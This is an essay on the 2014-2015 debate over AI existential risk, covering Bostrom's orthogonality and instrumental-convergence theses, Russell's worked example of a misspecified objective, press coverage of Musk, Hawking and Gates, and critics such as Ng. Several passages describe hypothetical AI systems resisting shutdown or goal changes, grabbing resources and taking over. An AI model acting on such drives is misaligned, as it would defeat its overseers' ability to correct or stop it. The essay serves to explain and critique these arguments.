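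The four scientists argue that civilisation owes everything it offers to human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve with AI to magnify that intelligence. Among the first things anyone would want from it, they suggest, is an end to poverty, disease and war. They think that no event in history would be bigger than the creation of AI, but that it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They briefly mention two nearer risks. Armed forces were considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets, and AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation.

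Looking further ahead, they write that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved". Taken literally, this is false, because the speed of light and the energy that computing requires limit what a computer of a given size can do. But they say it for a sound reason, which is that no law of physics prevents anyone from arranging particles to compute better than those in a brain. This is the one step on which the physicists had special authority, and it supports the point that Price and Tallinn had made from biology. Neither argument shows when such computers might be built.

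Hawking and colleagues take the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. He had written that machines with superhuman intelligence would "unquestionably" cause one, but they say only that such machines could repeatedly improve their own design. They write that one can imagine such technology outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers, out-manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that people cannot even understand. None of this requires a robot body like those of the Terminators in the newspapers of 2012, and a program with a bank account and an internet connection could attempt at least the first three.

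In Tegmark's earlier essay, these powers belonged to "whoever or whatever" controls the technology, so the danger might be either the machine or its owner. The article separates the two dangers, treating misuse as a short-term problem and loss of control as a long-term one. The short-term impact of AI "depends on who controls it", while the long-term impact depends on whether anybody can control it at all.

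The article's most famous passage is about neglect. If a superior alien civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, we would hardly tell it to call when it got here and promise to leave the lights on, but the four scientists thought this was more or less how people were treating AI. Russell later turned the joke into an e-mail exchange, in slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, in which the aliens give thirty to fifty years' notice and receive an out-of-office reply from humanity.

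The comparison assumes that the aliens exist, are on their way and have given a date. Nobody had such notice about AI, and the article's only argument for "a few decades" is the rapid progress it describes at the beginning. The aliens also have aims of their own when they arrive, whereas people will build the machines. Russell is more careful about timing in his slides. He grants that few AI researchers think superintelligence is imminent, but points out that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict. He also lists as a misconception the idea that a machine's intelligence follows Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), and Price and Tallinn had relied on a very similar idea.

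The article ends by claiming that although people face potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, "little serious research" goes on outside four non-profit institutes: the Cambridge centre, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the new Future of Life Institute. Moss (2014) points out on a Cambridge website that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Tegmark was also a founder of the Future of Life Institute. The *Independent*'s notes on the authors mention neither connection, though readers might have liked to know that the scientists were praising organisations they were involved in.

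Still, they were probably right about the amount of research. When Russell went through the other organised efforts for GiveWell, he had little to add: the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009, a US Air Force programme for testing autonomous systems, and a society for artificial general intelligence that sometimes discussed risk "in broad brushstrokes".

MIT News summarised the HuffPost version as stressing the need to spend more money on the subject. The *Independent*'s version doesn't mention money, and its only request is that everyone consider what they can do now. Tegmark's earlier essay had proposed a spending rule that the article left out. If there was even a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion in our lifetime, he wrote, it would be a reasonable precaution to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP on studying the issue and deciding what to do. Worldwide, that would have been more than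 $700 billion a year, roughly half of all spending on research and development at the time. But the first percentage doesn't justify the second, because how much to spend depends on how much the work would reduce the danger. The few dozen people working on the problem in 2014 would have had trouble spending even a billion dollars usefully.

### From ability to harm

Hawking and colleagues describe what a superintelligent machine could do and suggest that people might be unable to stop it, but they never explain why it would do harm. Being able to do harm is not enough to make it likely, which is why patients are right to let a surgeon operate even though she could kill most of them.

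In *Superintelligence*, published that summer, Bostrom gives an explanation that combines two theses, both of which he hedges. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in *Futures*, is a good short guide to it.

The first, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because by intelligence he means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. Brundage imagines an agent as clever as Einstein that wants only to count the blades of grass in a yard. This would be bizarre in a human, but it involves no contradiction, and engineers can combine knowledge and goals in a machine in ways that evolution never did. The physicist in Copenhagen told Tallinn's readers that a truly intelligent species would understand that life is precious. If the thesis is right, a machine might understand that people find life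 precious and still have no goal that made this matter. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and it doesn't make a bad goal likely, since engineers do not pick goals at random.

The second is the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. It builds on earlier work by Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The grass-counter will count more grass if nobody switches it off or changes its goal to counting daisies, and if it has more cameras and computers. It would therefore have reason to seek these things even without a fear of death or a love of power, and seeking them would bring it into conflict with anyone who wanted to switch it off or use the resources for something else.

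Together the theses lead to Bostrom's chapter "Is the default outcome doom?". Like the genie in a story, a superintelligence would do what its makers asked for rather than what they would later wish they had asked for. Brundage quotes an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

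For this to end in catastrophe, the machine must also be more powerful than everyone who might oppose it. Bostrom argues that one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals across the world. He defines the speed at which intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. At first people supply the effort. After a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the system's intelligence, *I*. If the difficulty stays the same, the speed is proportional to *I*, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence increases by the same amount each year. If it rises faster than that, progress slows down. This formula states Good's conjecture more clearly, but the outcome still depends on the difficulty, which nobody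 had measured.

Brundage collects three doubts about this part of the book. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks with many separate tools, so there is no single place to improve it, and one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, suspected that growing complexity might limit AI as it limits human minds, and remarked that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours without being superintelligent. He also said that people could make only informed guesses on this question. Hanson's doubt is the most damaging to Bostrom's picture of a single machine taking over, though it is less reassuring if a thousand rival machines all have slightly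 wrong goals.

Brundage concludes that the fast takeover remains unproven and that the policy chapters contain little anyone could act on. But he thinks Bostrom demolished the "null hypothesis" that society can ignore the future risks of AI today. This assessment is about right. Bostrom himself says only that human-level machine intelligence has a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century, and might come much sooner or much later. Even this modest claim justifies studying the matter, and it supports the aliens' "few decades" better than anything in the newspaper article does. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's attack on pesticides, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important.

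### Russell's version, and a worked case

Russell (2014) made the argument in a few hundred words in *Of myths and moonshine*, a November 2014 reply on the website Edge to *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He thought many people were attacking poor arguments, about faster chips or machines that wake up and turn evil, and ignoring the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom. The primary concern, he wrote, was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He meant decisions that can be expected to score well on the machine's utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes from better to worse and that a human designer has presumably written.

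Russell sees two problems. The formula may not match human values, which are very hard to define precisely. And any sufficiently capable system will act to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. He adds a point from the mathematics of optimisation. If the formula depends on only some of the world's variables, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values, and people who care about one of those may not like the result. He compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

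For example, suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between a factory's output, F, and something else people value, G, such as clean rivers. Each unit produces one unit of F or one of G. The value to people is the square root of F × G, which is high only if they have a fair amount of both. The best division is 50 units to each, which has a value of 50. But if the designer tells the machine only to maximise F, it puts all 100 units into the factory, because each unit used for rivers would reduce output by one. The value to people is then zero.

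A machine that divided the units at random would do much better, with an average value of about 39. The competent machine does worse because of its competence. This is what Russell means when he says the danger comes from good decisions, and it explains why he did not expect ordinary progress in AI to solve the problem.

The damage also depends on how much the machine controls. Suppose people keep the remaining units and use them as well as they can to make up for what the machine does:

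| Units the machine controls | Division (F, G) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | (50, 50) | 50 |
| 60 | (60, 40) | 49 |
| 80 | (80, 20) | 40 |
| 90 | (90, 10) | 30 |
| 99 | (99, 1) | 10 |
| 100 | (100, 0) | 0 |

As long as the machine controls no more than half of the units, the bad instructions cause no loss, because people can put more of their own units toward the rivers. Even when it controls 60, the loss is barely noticeable, and a company might reasonably conclude from years of good results that the instructions were fine.

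The disaster in this example depends on several assumptions, including the formula for true value and the designer's complete omission of G. If the true value were F + G, output could replace rivers entirely, and (100, 0) would be as good as any other division. If the designer included both but gave F slightly too much weight, 60 per cent instead of 50, the machine would choose (60, 40) and people would lose about 1 unit of value out of 50. Small errors might do more harm in practice. In a later piece for Edge, Russell wrote that nobody yet understood how far better decision-making by machines might increase the harm from small errors in their values.

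A third assumption is that the total stays at 100. A very capable machine might turn 100 units into 1,000. If people kept 10 of them for the rivers, the division would be (990, 10), worth more than 99, and people would be nearly twice as well off as before, even with bad instructions. To ruin them, the machine would have to take the last few units as well. So the argument needs Russell's second problem, the drive for resources, as much as the first, because that drive gives a reason to expect the machine to take everything.

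Finally, the machine must push F as high as it can. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, notes that Russell's claim about neglected variables is not obviously true. The claim probably holds when maximising takes some variable to unusual values, but it may not when the system only has to reach plausible ones. A machine that must produce 50 units and then stop has no reason to change the other variables, though companies rarely set such a limit. Russell wrote "often", which leaves room for such exceptions.

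The obvious fix is to add a rule, such as always leaving at least 20 units for the rivers. The machine then chooses (80, 20), worth 40. That is much better, but the rule protects only what somebody remembered to mention. Russell had told GiveWell in February that training would not avoid the difficulty either. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns from a signal it receives when it does well, and somebody still has to define when to send it. The only available model for teaching a mind to behave acceptably was bringing up children, which is far from perfect and might not work on machines.

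He saw less danger in what he called a theorem-prover, a system that could only check whether statements were true. It takes no actions, so most of the harm it could do depends on how people use its answers, and the main question is who may use it. Bostrom was warier of a similar idea, an "oracle" that only answers questions. Brundage reports that Bostrom found most intuitively appealing safeguards surprisingly dangerous.

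### Rutherford's moonshine

Russell's title alludes to a remark by Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on radioactivity, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a street near Russell Square in London. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who also replied to Lanier, had suggested that the wait for such a breakthrough might last centuries. Russell answered that in this case it had lasted hours.

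The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible in his own field, but not that the sceptics about AI were wrong. Russell chose a case in which the expert was mistaken, and people seldom retell the cases in which the expert was right. Researchers have also predicted advances in AI that didn't happen. Good, for example, expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

Szilard also had only the idea in those hours, and didn't yet know which element would sustain a chain reaction. German chemists split uranium at the end of 1938, Szilard showed in March 1939 that splitting it releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Somebody who took him seriously in 1933 would have had nearly twelve years to prepare. That supports Russell's case for early research fairly well, though it makes the example less alarming than if the whole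 change had happened overnight.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), a blogger's review of a later book by Russell, makes the same kind of point half-jokingly. It cites the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. By that rule, we should believe Russell that superintelligence is possible. But most of his opponents accepted that it was possible and thought it remote or manageable, and Clarke's rule doesn't cover either of those claims.

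Russell wrote that he needed "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility", and he did not claim to have proved anything. This standard is very low and invites the objection about demons and tiny probabilities, but it can be low because he asked for so little. He wanted AI researchers to change their goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence "provably aligned with human values". His model was fusion research, where physicists treat containing the hot gas as part of the job. He did not want governments to regulate basic research. He thought such regulation was neither feasible nor well aimed, and he said that nobody in the field was calling for it.

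The comparison with fusion is a little too favourable to AI. A fusion reactor that cannot contain its gas produces no power, so physicists have to work on containment, but a program with slightly wrong goals can make a lot of money before the error causes trouble, as the upper rows of the table suggest. Russell still expected practical pressure to solve the problem, because even fairly unintelligent machines would have to understand what people value to work among them. In his later piece for Edge, he said machines could learn this from the enormous record of human behaviour in writing and on film, and from behaviour they could observe directly. He admitted that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and he did not think the problem would be easy in practice. *The View from Here*, a later Air Mail article about him, calls his proposal a "relatively straightforward change in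 approach", a stronger claim than he had made in these early pieces.

### Why AI researchers had ignored the question

The argument fits into a few hundred words, yet the people who built AI had spent little time on it. In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most of his colleagues had no interest in the long-term effects of success. In a conversation with GiveWell on 28 February 2014, two months before the newspaper article, he gave four reasons for this neglect.

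The first reason was that the subject did not seem serious. For years it had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI world whose members usually lacked strong technical credentials. Price had said much the same about philosophers and scientists in general. The second was defensiveness. Researchers had invested their careers in the benefits of AI, and some took any talk of danger as an attack on the field by people afraid of technology. Russell thought they had misjudged their own interests, because society tolerates a powerful technology only if it looks safe, as the nuclear power industry had discovered. The third was that work on an abstract, distant risk would take time from researchers' current projects. The field was also large and fragmented, with no international organisation to issue guidelines on ethics and good practice.

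These reasons are plausible, and they came from someone who had spent decades among the people he was describing, but they are impressions recorded in GiveWell's summary of a single conversation. All four would apply equally if the danger were imaginary. Researchers who react defensively are sometimes right, and one who stays with her current project may have judged sensibly that she had nothing useful to contribute to the other one. The lack of a common organisation helps explain why there were no guidelines, but it is a weaker explanation of why individual scientists did not write papers. The list also leaves out the simplest explanation, that most researchers thought such machines were too far off. Russell had himself described the AAAI panel's view this way. He replied that the case for waiting had weakened over the previous five to ten years, as progress in many parts of AI sped up.

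He thought the main obstacle to research on the risks was the lack of a technical framework, meaning an agreed set of definitions and problems on which a graduate student could make progress and publish. He suggested shutting about a dozen researchers away for a week or two to work one out. They would then need a few years to publish it and get some useful results, after which they might apply to the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the American military's research agency, for a proper programme. He thought it conceivable, but unlikely, that either agency would fund the work before then.

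## 2014 and 2015: Musk, Hawking and Gates in the news

Most people who heard in these years that AI might be dangerous probably heard it from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking or Bill Gates, rather than from Russell or Bostrom. Between August 2014 and January 2015, the three men made a handful of statements on the subject, each of which takes less than a minute to read aloud.

### Musk on Twitter and at MIT

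Musk ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he had also joined Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and the actor Ashton Kutcher in investing $40 million in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain. In June 2014 he told the television channel CNBC that he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" in AI because he thought the outcome could be dangerous.

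On 3 August 2014 (2 August in some reports), Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second message he hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is not needed after that.

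Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) printed both messages in full, though Musk had not mentioned robots in either. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* (2014) described *Superintelligence* as a book that "involves a robot uprising". Newcomb's ABC News article, *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), began, "It's not a nuclear war that Elon Musk fears the most." But Musk had compared how dangerous the two technologies could become, not how much he feared them. A person can think AI potentially worse than nuclear war and still worry more about nuclear war because it seems more likely or closer.

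On 24 October, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, an audience member asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it, and whether it was anywhere near ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* has a transcript of his answer. Musk said that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, maybe national and international, so that "we don't do something very foolish". He said that "we're summoning the demon", and that in stories, the man with the pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it "doesn't work out". He did not say how near the technology was.

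Reporters repeated Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" but left out his doubt. In *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, published in *Time*, Kedmey (2014) wrote that Musk had given his warning "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had qualified it with "if I had to guess", "probably" and "maybe". The International Business Times headline *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* named two dangers that Musk had not mentioned in his answer.

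Musk's guess was a ranking of threats, not an estimate of how likely AI was to end humanity. If AI had one chance in a thousand of ending humanity this century and no other danger had more than one in ten thousand, AI would be the biggest existential threat by a wide margin. Even so, a health minister would have had a more urgent problem in Ebola, which was killing thousands of people in West Africa that autumn but could hardly have ended humanity.

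### Hawking to the BBC, and Gates on Reddit

BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that Hawking gave the warning in response to a question about his new communication system, which used a basic form of AI. Hawking could not speak because of motor neurone disease, and Intel had just built the system for him. Its software, from the British company SwiftKey, learned how he wrote and suggested his next word.

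Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* quotes Hawking more fully. He said that the primitive forms of AI people already had "have proved very useful", but that full AI, if people developed it, "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that such a machine would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, while people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete "and would be superseded".

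This is a short version of Good's argument. Hawking now said that machines would repeatedly improve themselves, whereas his May article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had claimed only that they could. His comparison with evolution is also a little unfair to people, who have used writing, schools and computers to improve their abilities far faster than their brains have evolved. Even if machines did supersede people, people would not necessarily die out.

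The BBC included the remark about usefulness further down, and it also asked Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the conversation program Cleverbot, for a more cheerful view. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge "for a decently long time", but he expected full AI within the next few decades and said that nobody could know whether it would help us, ignore us or "conceivably" destroy us. He differed from Hawking mostly in being more hopeful. Other outlets were less careful. The London newspaper City A.M. opened its report on Hawking with "the robot revolution", and Audioboom's *Could Artificial Intelligence signal the end of the human race?* (2014) introduced him with a reference to the *Terminator* films, as many reporters had done with the Cambridge centre in 2012.

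Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, took questions from the public on Reddit on 28 January 2015. When a user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, he answered, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He wrote that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive "if we manage it well", but that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

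The Week's *Bill Gates* turned this into a headline that AI "is a threat to humans". TechRadar's *Scared of robots* acknowledged that Gates was more measured than Hawking, but illustrated the article with Asimo, Honda's walking robot, and the caption "Asimo's going to get you". Gates did talk about robots that day, and Design News (2015) quotes him predicting, with evident pleasure, that within ten years they would be able to pick fruit and move hospital patients.

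### What a sentence leaves out

The four statements differ a good deal in what they kept of the longer arguments that Bostrom, Russell and the four scientists had published the same year:

| Statement | Benefits of AI | Signs of doubt | How the harm would happen | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's tweets, August 2014 | None | "Potentially" | Not explained | Be careful; read Bostrom |
| Musk at MIT, October 2014 | None | "If I had to guess" | The makers overrate their control | Be careful; perhaps regulate |
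| Hawking, December 2014 | Existing AI is useful | "Could" | Machines improve themselves faster than people evolve | Nothing |
| Gates, January 2015 | Machines do many jobs | A rough date only | Not explained | Nothing |

All three men repeated the idea that machines may come to surpass people, but none explained why such a machine would do anything people disliked. Bostrom and Russell argue that a machine that is very good at achieving a slightly wrong goal will push aside whatever is in the way. Without this explanation, listeners have to supply a motive themselves, and films offer one. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, finds that in stories such as *Terminator* and *The Matrix*, a machine becomes conscious and rebels against its makers, neither of which Russell's argument requires.

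The missing step fits into two sentences, so lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting it. Hawking later supplied it in a better short statement of the danger than any in the table. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he said, explaining that a superintelligent machine would be extremely good at reaching its goals, which means trouble if they differ from ours. Nerlich (2023) dates this remark to 2017 in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a University of Nottingham blog post surveying British press reports.

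Nobody in the table asks for research either, although that was the main request of the longer texts. Only Gates suggests that the danger was neglected, by saying he was puzzled that others were not concerned. Musk did pledge $10 million for research in the same month as Gates's answer. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) also notes that Tech Times and Business Insider had remarked, after the tweet, on how few research centres studied such risks. But at MIT the remedy Musk suggested was "some regulatory oversight". Russell did not want basic research regulated, and Musk's suggestion might not have covered it, but a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that the people worried about AI wanted governments to hold it back.

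### Bombs and demons

The comparison with nuclear weapons conveys the scale of the danger more quickly than all but a very few other examples could. Most people know that scientists built a device that can destroy a city, that governments have had to guard such weapons ever since, and that a single failure could be catastrophic.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading in other respects. Inspectors can weigh and count the scarce materials a bomb needs, but a program runs on ordinary hardware and its owner can copy it in minutes. Inspectors would have something comparable to look for only if the most capable AI systems turned out to need very large, conspicuous computers.

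A nuclear attack also needs somebody to order it, and deterrence, to the extent that it works, works by frightening that person. Nobody orders a loss of control over AI, so there is nobody to deter. Someone who takes the comparison literally will think of keeping AI from people who would misuse it, but the book Musk was recommending is mostly about the danger of AI even when well-meaning people build it.

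Hiroshima ended any argument about whether the bomb worked, but AI offers no such visible demonstration of its danger. A machine with slightly wrong goals might do excellent work for years, as the factory example above suggests, and give nobody a reason to act. Comparing AI to a bomb also leaves out AI's benefits, because a bomb only destroys. Nuclear fission as a whole, including power stations, would have been a fairer comparison.

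Bostrom also used the image of a bomb. In a passage that Nerlich quotes from a 2016 *Guardian* profile, he compares people facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". The children mean no harm, so his version doesn't imply a deliberate user, but it still implies a sudden disaster. Nerlich wonders whether a bomb is the right metaphor and leaves her readers to discuss it. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt had suggested another in January 2015, when he pointed out that Ebola and HIV wreak havoc without any power of reflection. The comparison with viruses fits simple programs that spread widely better than it fits a machine that plans.

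Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon sounded sillier than his comparison to nuclear weapons, but it is closer to what Bostrom meant. The man with the pentagram in Musk's image wants something useful and wrongly trusts his precautions. Unlike a nuclear threat, the danger in this story requires no rare material and no enemy. But demons are wicked, while a machine need only be indifferent to do harm. The image was also very easy to laugh at, since demons do not exist. Sandberg had already used summoning them as his example of a risk that most people would not take seriously.

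### Counting the coverage

A collection of bad headlines is weak evidence about the press as a whole. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured coverage more systematically. They gathered every article that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and the spring of 2016, more than three million, and picked out the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". This left more than 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid workers read each one, rated how optimistic it was about the future of AI on a five-point scale, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it contained. The concerns included loss of control, lost jobs, military uses and a lack of progress.

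Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds of coverage rose steeply from late 2009, nearly five years before Musk's tweet, so the warnings of 2014 and 2015 cannot have started the rise. Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know what did, but they mention the new success of neural networks and the newspaper's front-page story about the AAAI panel, which Horvitz had chaired.

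The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study, and "doomsday" joined "driverless vehicles" among the newspaper's keywords most closely linked with AI. Even so, the researchers found only 231 mentions of this fear in thirty years, or fewer than 3 for every 100 paragraphs. Hope that AI would improve healthcare and fear that it would take people's jobs also grew. The link between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, contrary to the usual complaint about Terminators.

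These numbers are imprecise, partly because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if even one of the three workers marked it. They tested this rule on military uses and found that about one marked paragraph in five did not really express the concern. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. If loss of control had the same error rate, some 45 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Such mistakes should occur in every period, so the tripling is probably real, though it is based on small numbers. The workers agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether a paragraph concerned AI, but only 70 per cent on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

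The *New York Times* is also only one newspaper, and its articles show what journalists wrote, not necessarily what readers believed. As a partial check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Concern about loss of control became more common there too. This gives the finding some support, but Reddit users were not representative of the public, and many of them presumably read the same news.

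For a narrower count, Nerlich searched the newspaper database Nexis in June 2023 for English-language articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found over 2,000 since 2005. The number picked up from around 2017, which she attributes to progress in machine learning and growing ethical concern. She based her history on the roughly 200 articles that appeared in British newspapers, the first in 2007.

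Her graph shows little sign of a wave of alarm in 2014 and 2015, which is strange if the famous statements set one off. Her search phrase may be part of the reason. Musk said "existential threat", Hawking said "the end of the human race" and Gates said "concern", so her search would have missed a report of any of these statements unless the journalist added the technical term. Bostrom's count of papers on human extinction had the same weakness. She also did not divide her count by the number of all articles about AI, which was rising, so her count cannot show that coverage became more fearful.

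Her reading does help to show who was quoted. Rees and the Cambridge centre dominated from 2012, and from 2015 Musk's name appeared more and more often beside those of Rees and Bostrom. She describes Shadbolt, an AI specialist with a more moderate message, as apparently "a lone voice". Her corpus was bound to favour people who were alarmed, because those who think the risk is unreal have less reason to use the phrase. Fast and Horvitz studied a much wider range of coverage and found it mostly optimistic. The two results are compatible, because newspapers could be generally hopeful about AI and still quote the same few famous people when they wrote about the end of humanity.

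A later study shows that influential technology commentators were still shaping the debate after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. For *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) read 31 texts by such commentators, most of them from 2023. They classed 13 texts as enthusiastic, 10 as catastrophist and 5 as critical of both camps, while 3 presented several views. They had chosen the texts to cover the range of opinion, so these figures do not measure which opinion was more common. They object that both camps talk about AI as though it acted by itself, which hides the people who develop it. The same objection applies to Hawking's phrase "take off on its own", though he and his coauthors had said in their May 2014 article that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it.

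Goode is more sympathetic to vivid language. He accepts that much of the coverage is sensational, but argues that "evocative stories" can draw people into a debate about a distant and technical subject when knowledge alone does not. Musk's tweet, for example, named a difficult book by an Oxford philosopher, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, readers shared or liked the tweet thousands of times. But Goode also observes that journalists use Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, both as shorthand for the danger and to mock anyone who takes it seriously.

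### Who counts as an expert

Hawking was a physicist and Musk a manufacturer of cars and rockets. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls such people "expanding experts" because they carry their undisputed standing in one field into another where their knowledge is questionable. Galanos follows their statements about AI as an existential threat through the press between 2014 and 2018 and traces an impact on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos finds an "overall absence of experts" in these debates and recommends that governments bring AI specialists into policymaking. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos says that Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with "little to no AI programming knowledge".

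This is largely right about the headlines, but the claim about governments is harder to establish. A committee that quoted Hawking might have taken up AI anyway, because the technology was advancing quickly and companies were investing heavily in it. To show that the warnings made the difference, one would need to know what the same officials would have written without them.

Experts seem absent partly because of which coverage one reads. Russell, who worked on AI, made the same case as Hawking in the same article, but the *Independent*'s headline left him out. Other AI researchers signed open letters from January 2015. Specialists with a milder view also received attention, though less of it. The BBC featured Carpenter, and Imperial College London responded to Hawking with a video by its professor of robotics, Murray Shanahan. Ingram introduces Shanahan as one of many academics with a less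 pessimistic outlook.

Defenders of the warnings can also reply that an argument is no worse for coming from a physicist, since whether machines with badly chosen goals would resist correction does not depend on who says so. This is correct, and it is a good defense of the long texts, which a reader can check step by step, but a much weaker defense of a tweet. Someone who reads only that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons can only ask how much the speaker knows. The Christian Science Monitor also looked to the speaker when it wrote that such comments would be easy to dismiss if they did not come from an entrepreneur as prominent as Musk. If a newspaper treats Musk's prominence as evidence, it is fair to object that he lacks training.

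It is less obvious what training would have qualified anyone to judge the danger. Whether matter can be arranged to think better than a brain is partly a question for physicists. How soon engineers might manage it is a question for AI researchers, but they disagreed wildly. In a later survey of researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, a few dozen were completely certain that human-level AI would arrive before 2050. The blogger behind Slate Star Codex, who discussed the survey, said people often claimed that no serious researcher held this view. How a society copes with a dangerous technology is a question for historians, lawyers and economists, and being able to program a computer hardly helps to answer it, though it does help in predicting how soon the technology might arrive.

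Knowing a field does not make someone good at judging its risks. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives the simple safety rule that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He complains that well-qualified commentators on AI overlook this rule, although they "should certainly know better".

Specialists also have interests of their own. In the talk, Galanos notes that researchers who built AI from explicit rules remembered the "AI winters", when funding dried up after inflated promises, and often criticised talk of existential risk. They may have been right, but they also had budgets to protect. For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, Galanos drew on interviews with 25 British AI specialists about the years 2017 to 2019, and concluded that hype strongly influences research in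 the field and that researchers add to it. This is a reason to doubt that involving more specialists would automatically calm the debate.

AI experts disagreed about the danger. A few days before Gates answered beastcoin's question, Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research laboratory, said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed any great risk. Russell, who like Horvitz knew far more about AI than Hawking did, thought Hawking was right.

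## 2014 to 2016: objections from AI researchers and other critics

Andrew Ng thought Hawking was worrying centuries too early. Ng had taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and sat on the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009. By 2015 he was chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In February of that year an interviewer raised the dangers other people saw in superintelligent machines. Ng's answer, reported in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, became the best-known objection of the period. He said he did not work on the problem for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few hundred years, he argued, people may have colonised Mars and pollution there may be killing them, but nobody can do anything useful about it today.

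Ng gave a technical reason for thinking the problem remote. Translation programs had by then been trained on nearly every text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This was a fair point about the programs of 2015, but it does not show how long the new algorithms would take to find, and a machine might also reach human-level ability without learning the way people do.

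He accepted that some AI might turn evil one day, perhaps in hundreds of years, "maybe thousands of years from now", and added that he didn't know. But he disputed the claim that the danger was neglected, arguing that there is nothing wrong with nobody working on a problem if nobody can do productive work on it yet.

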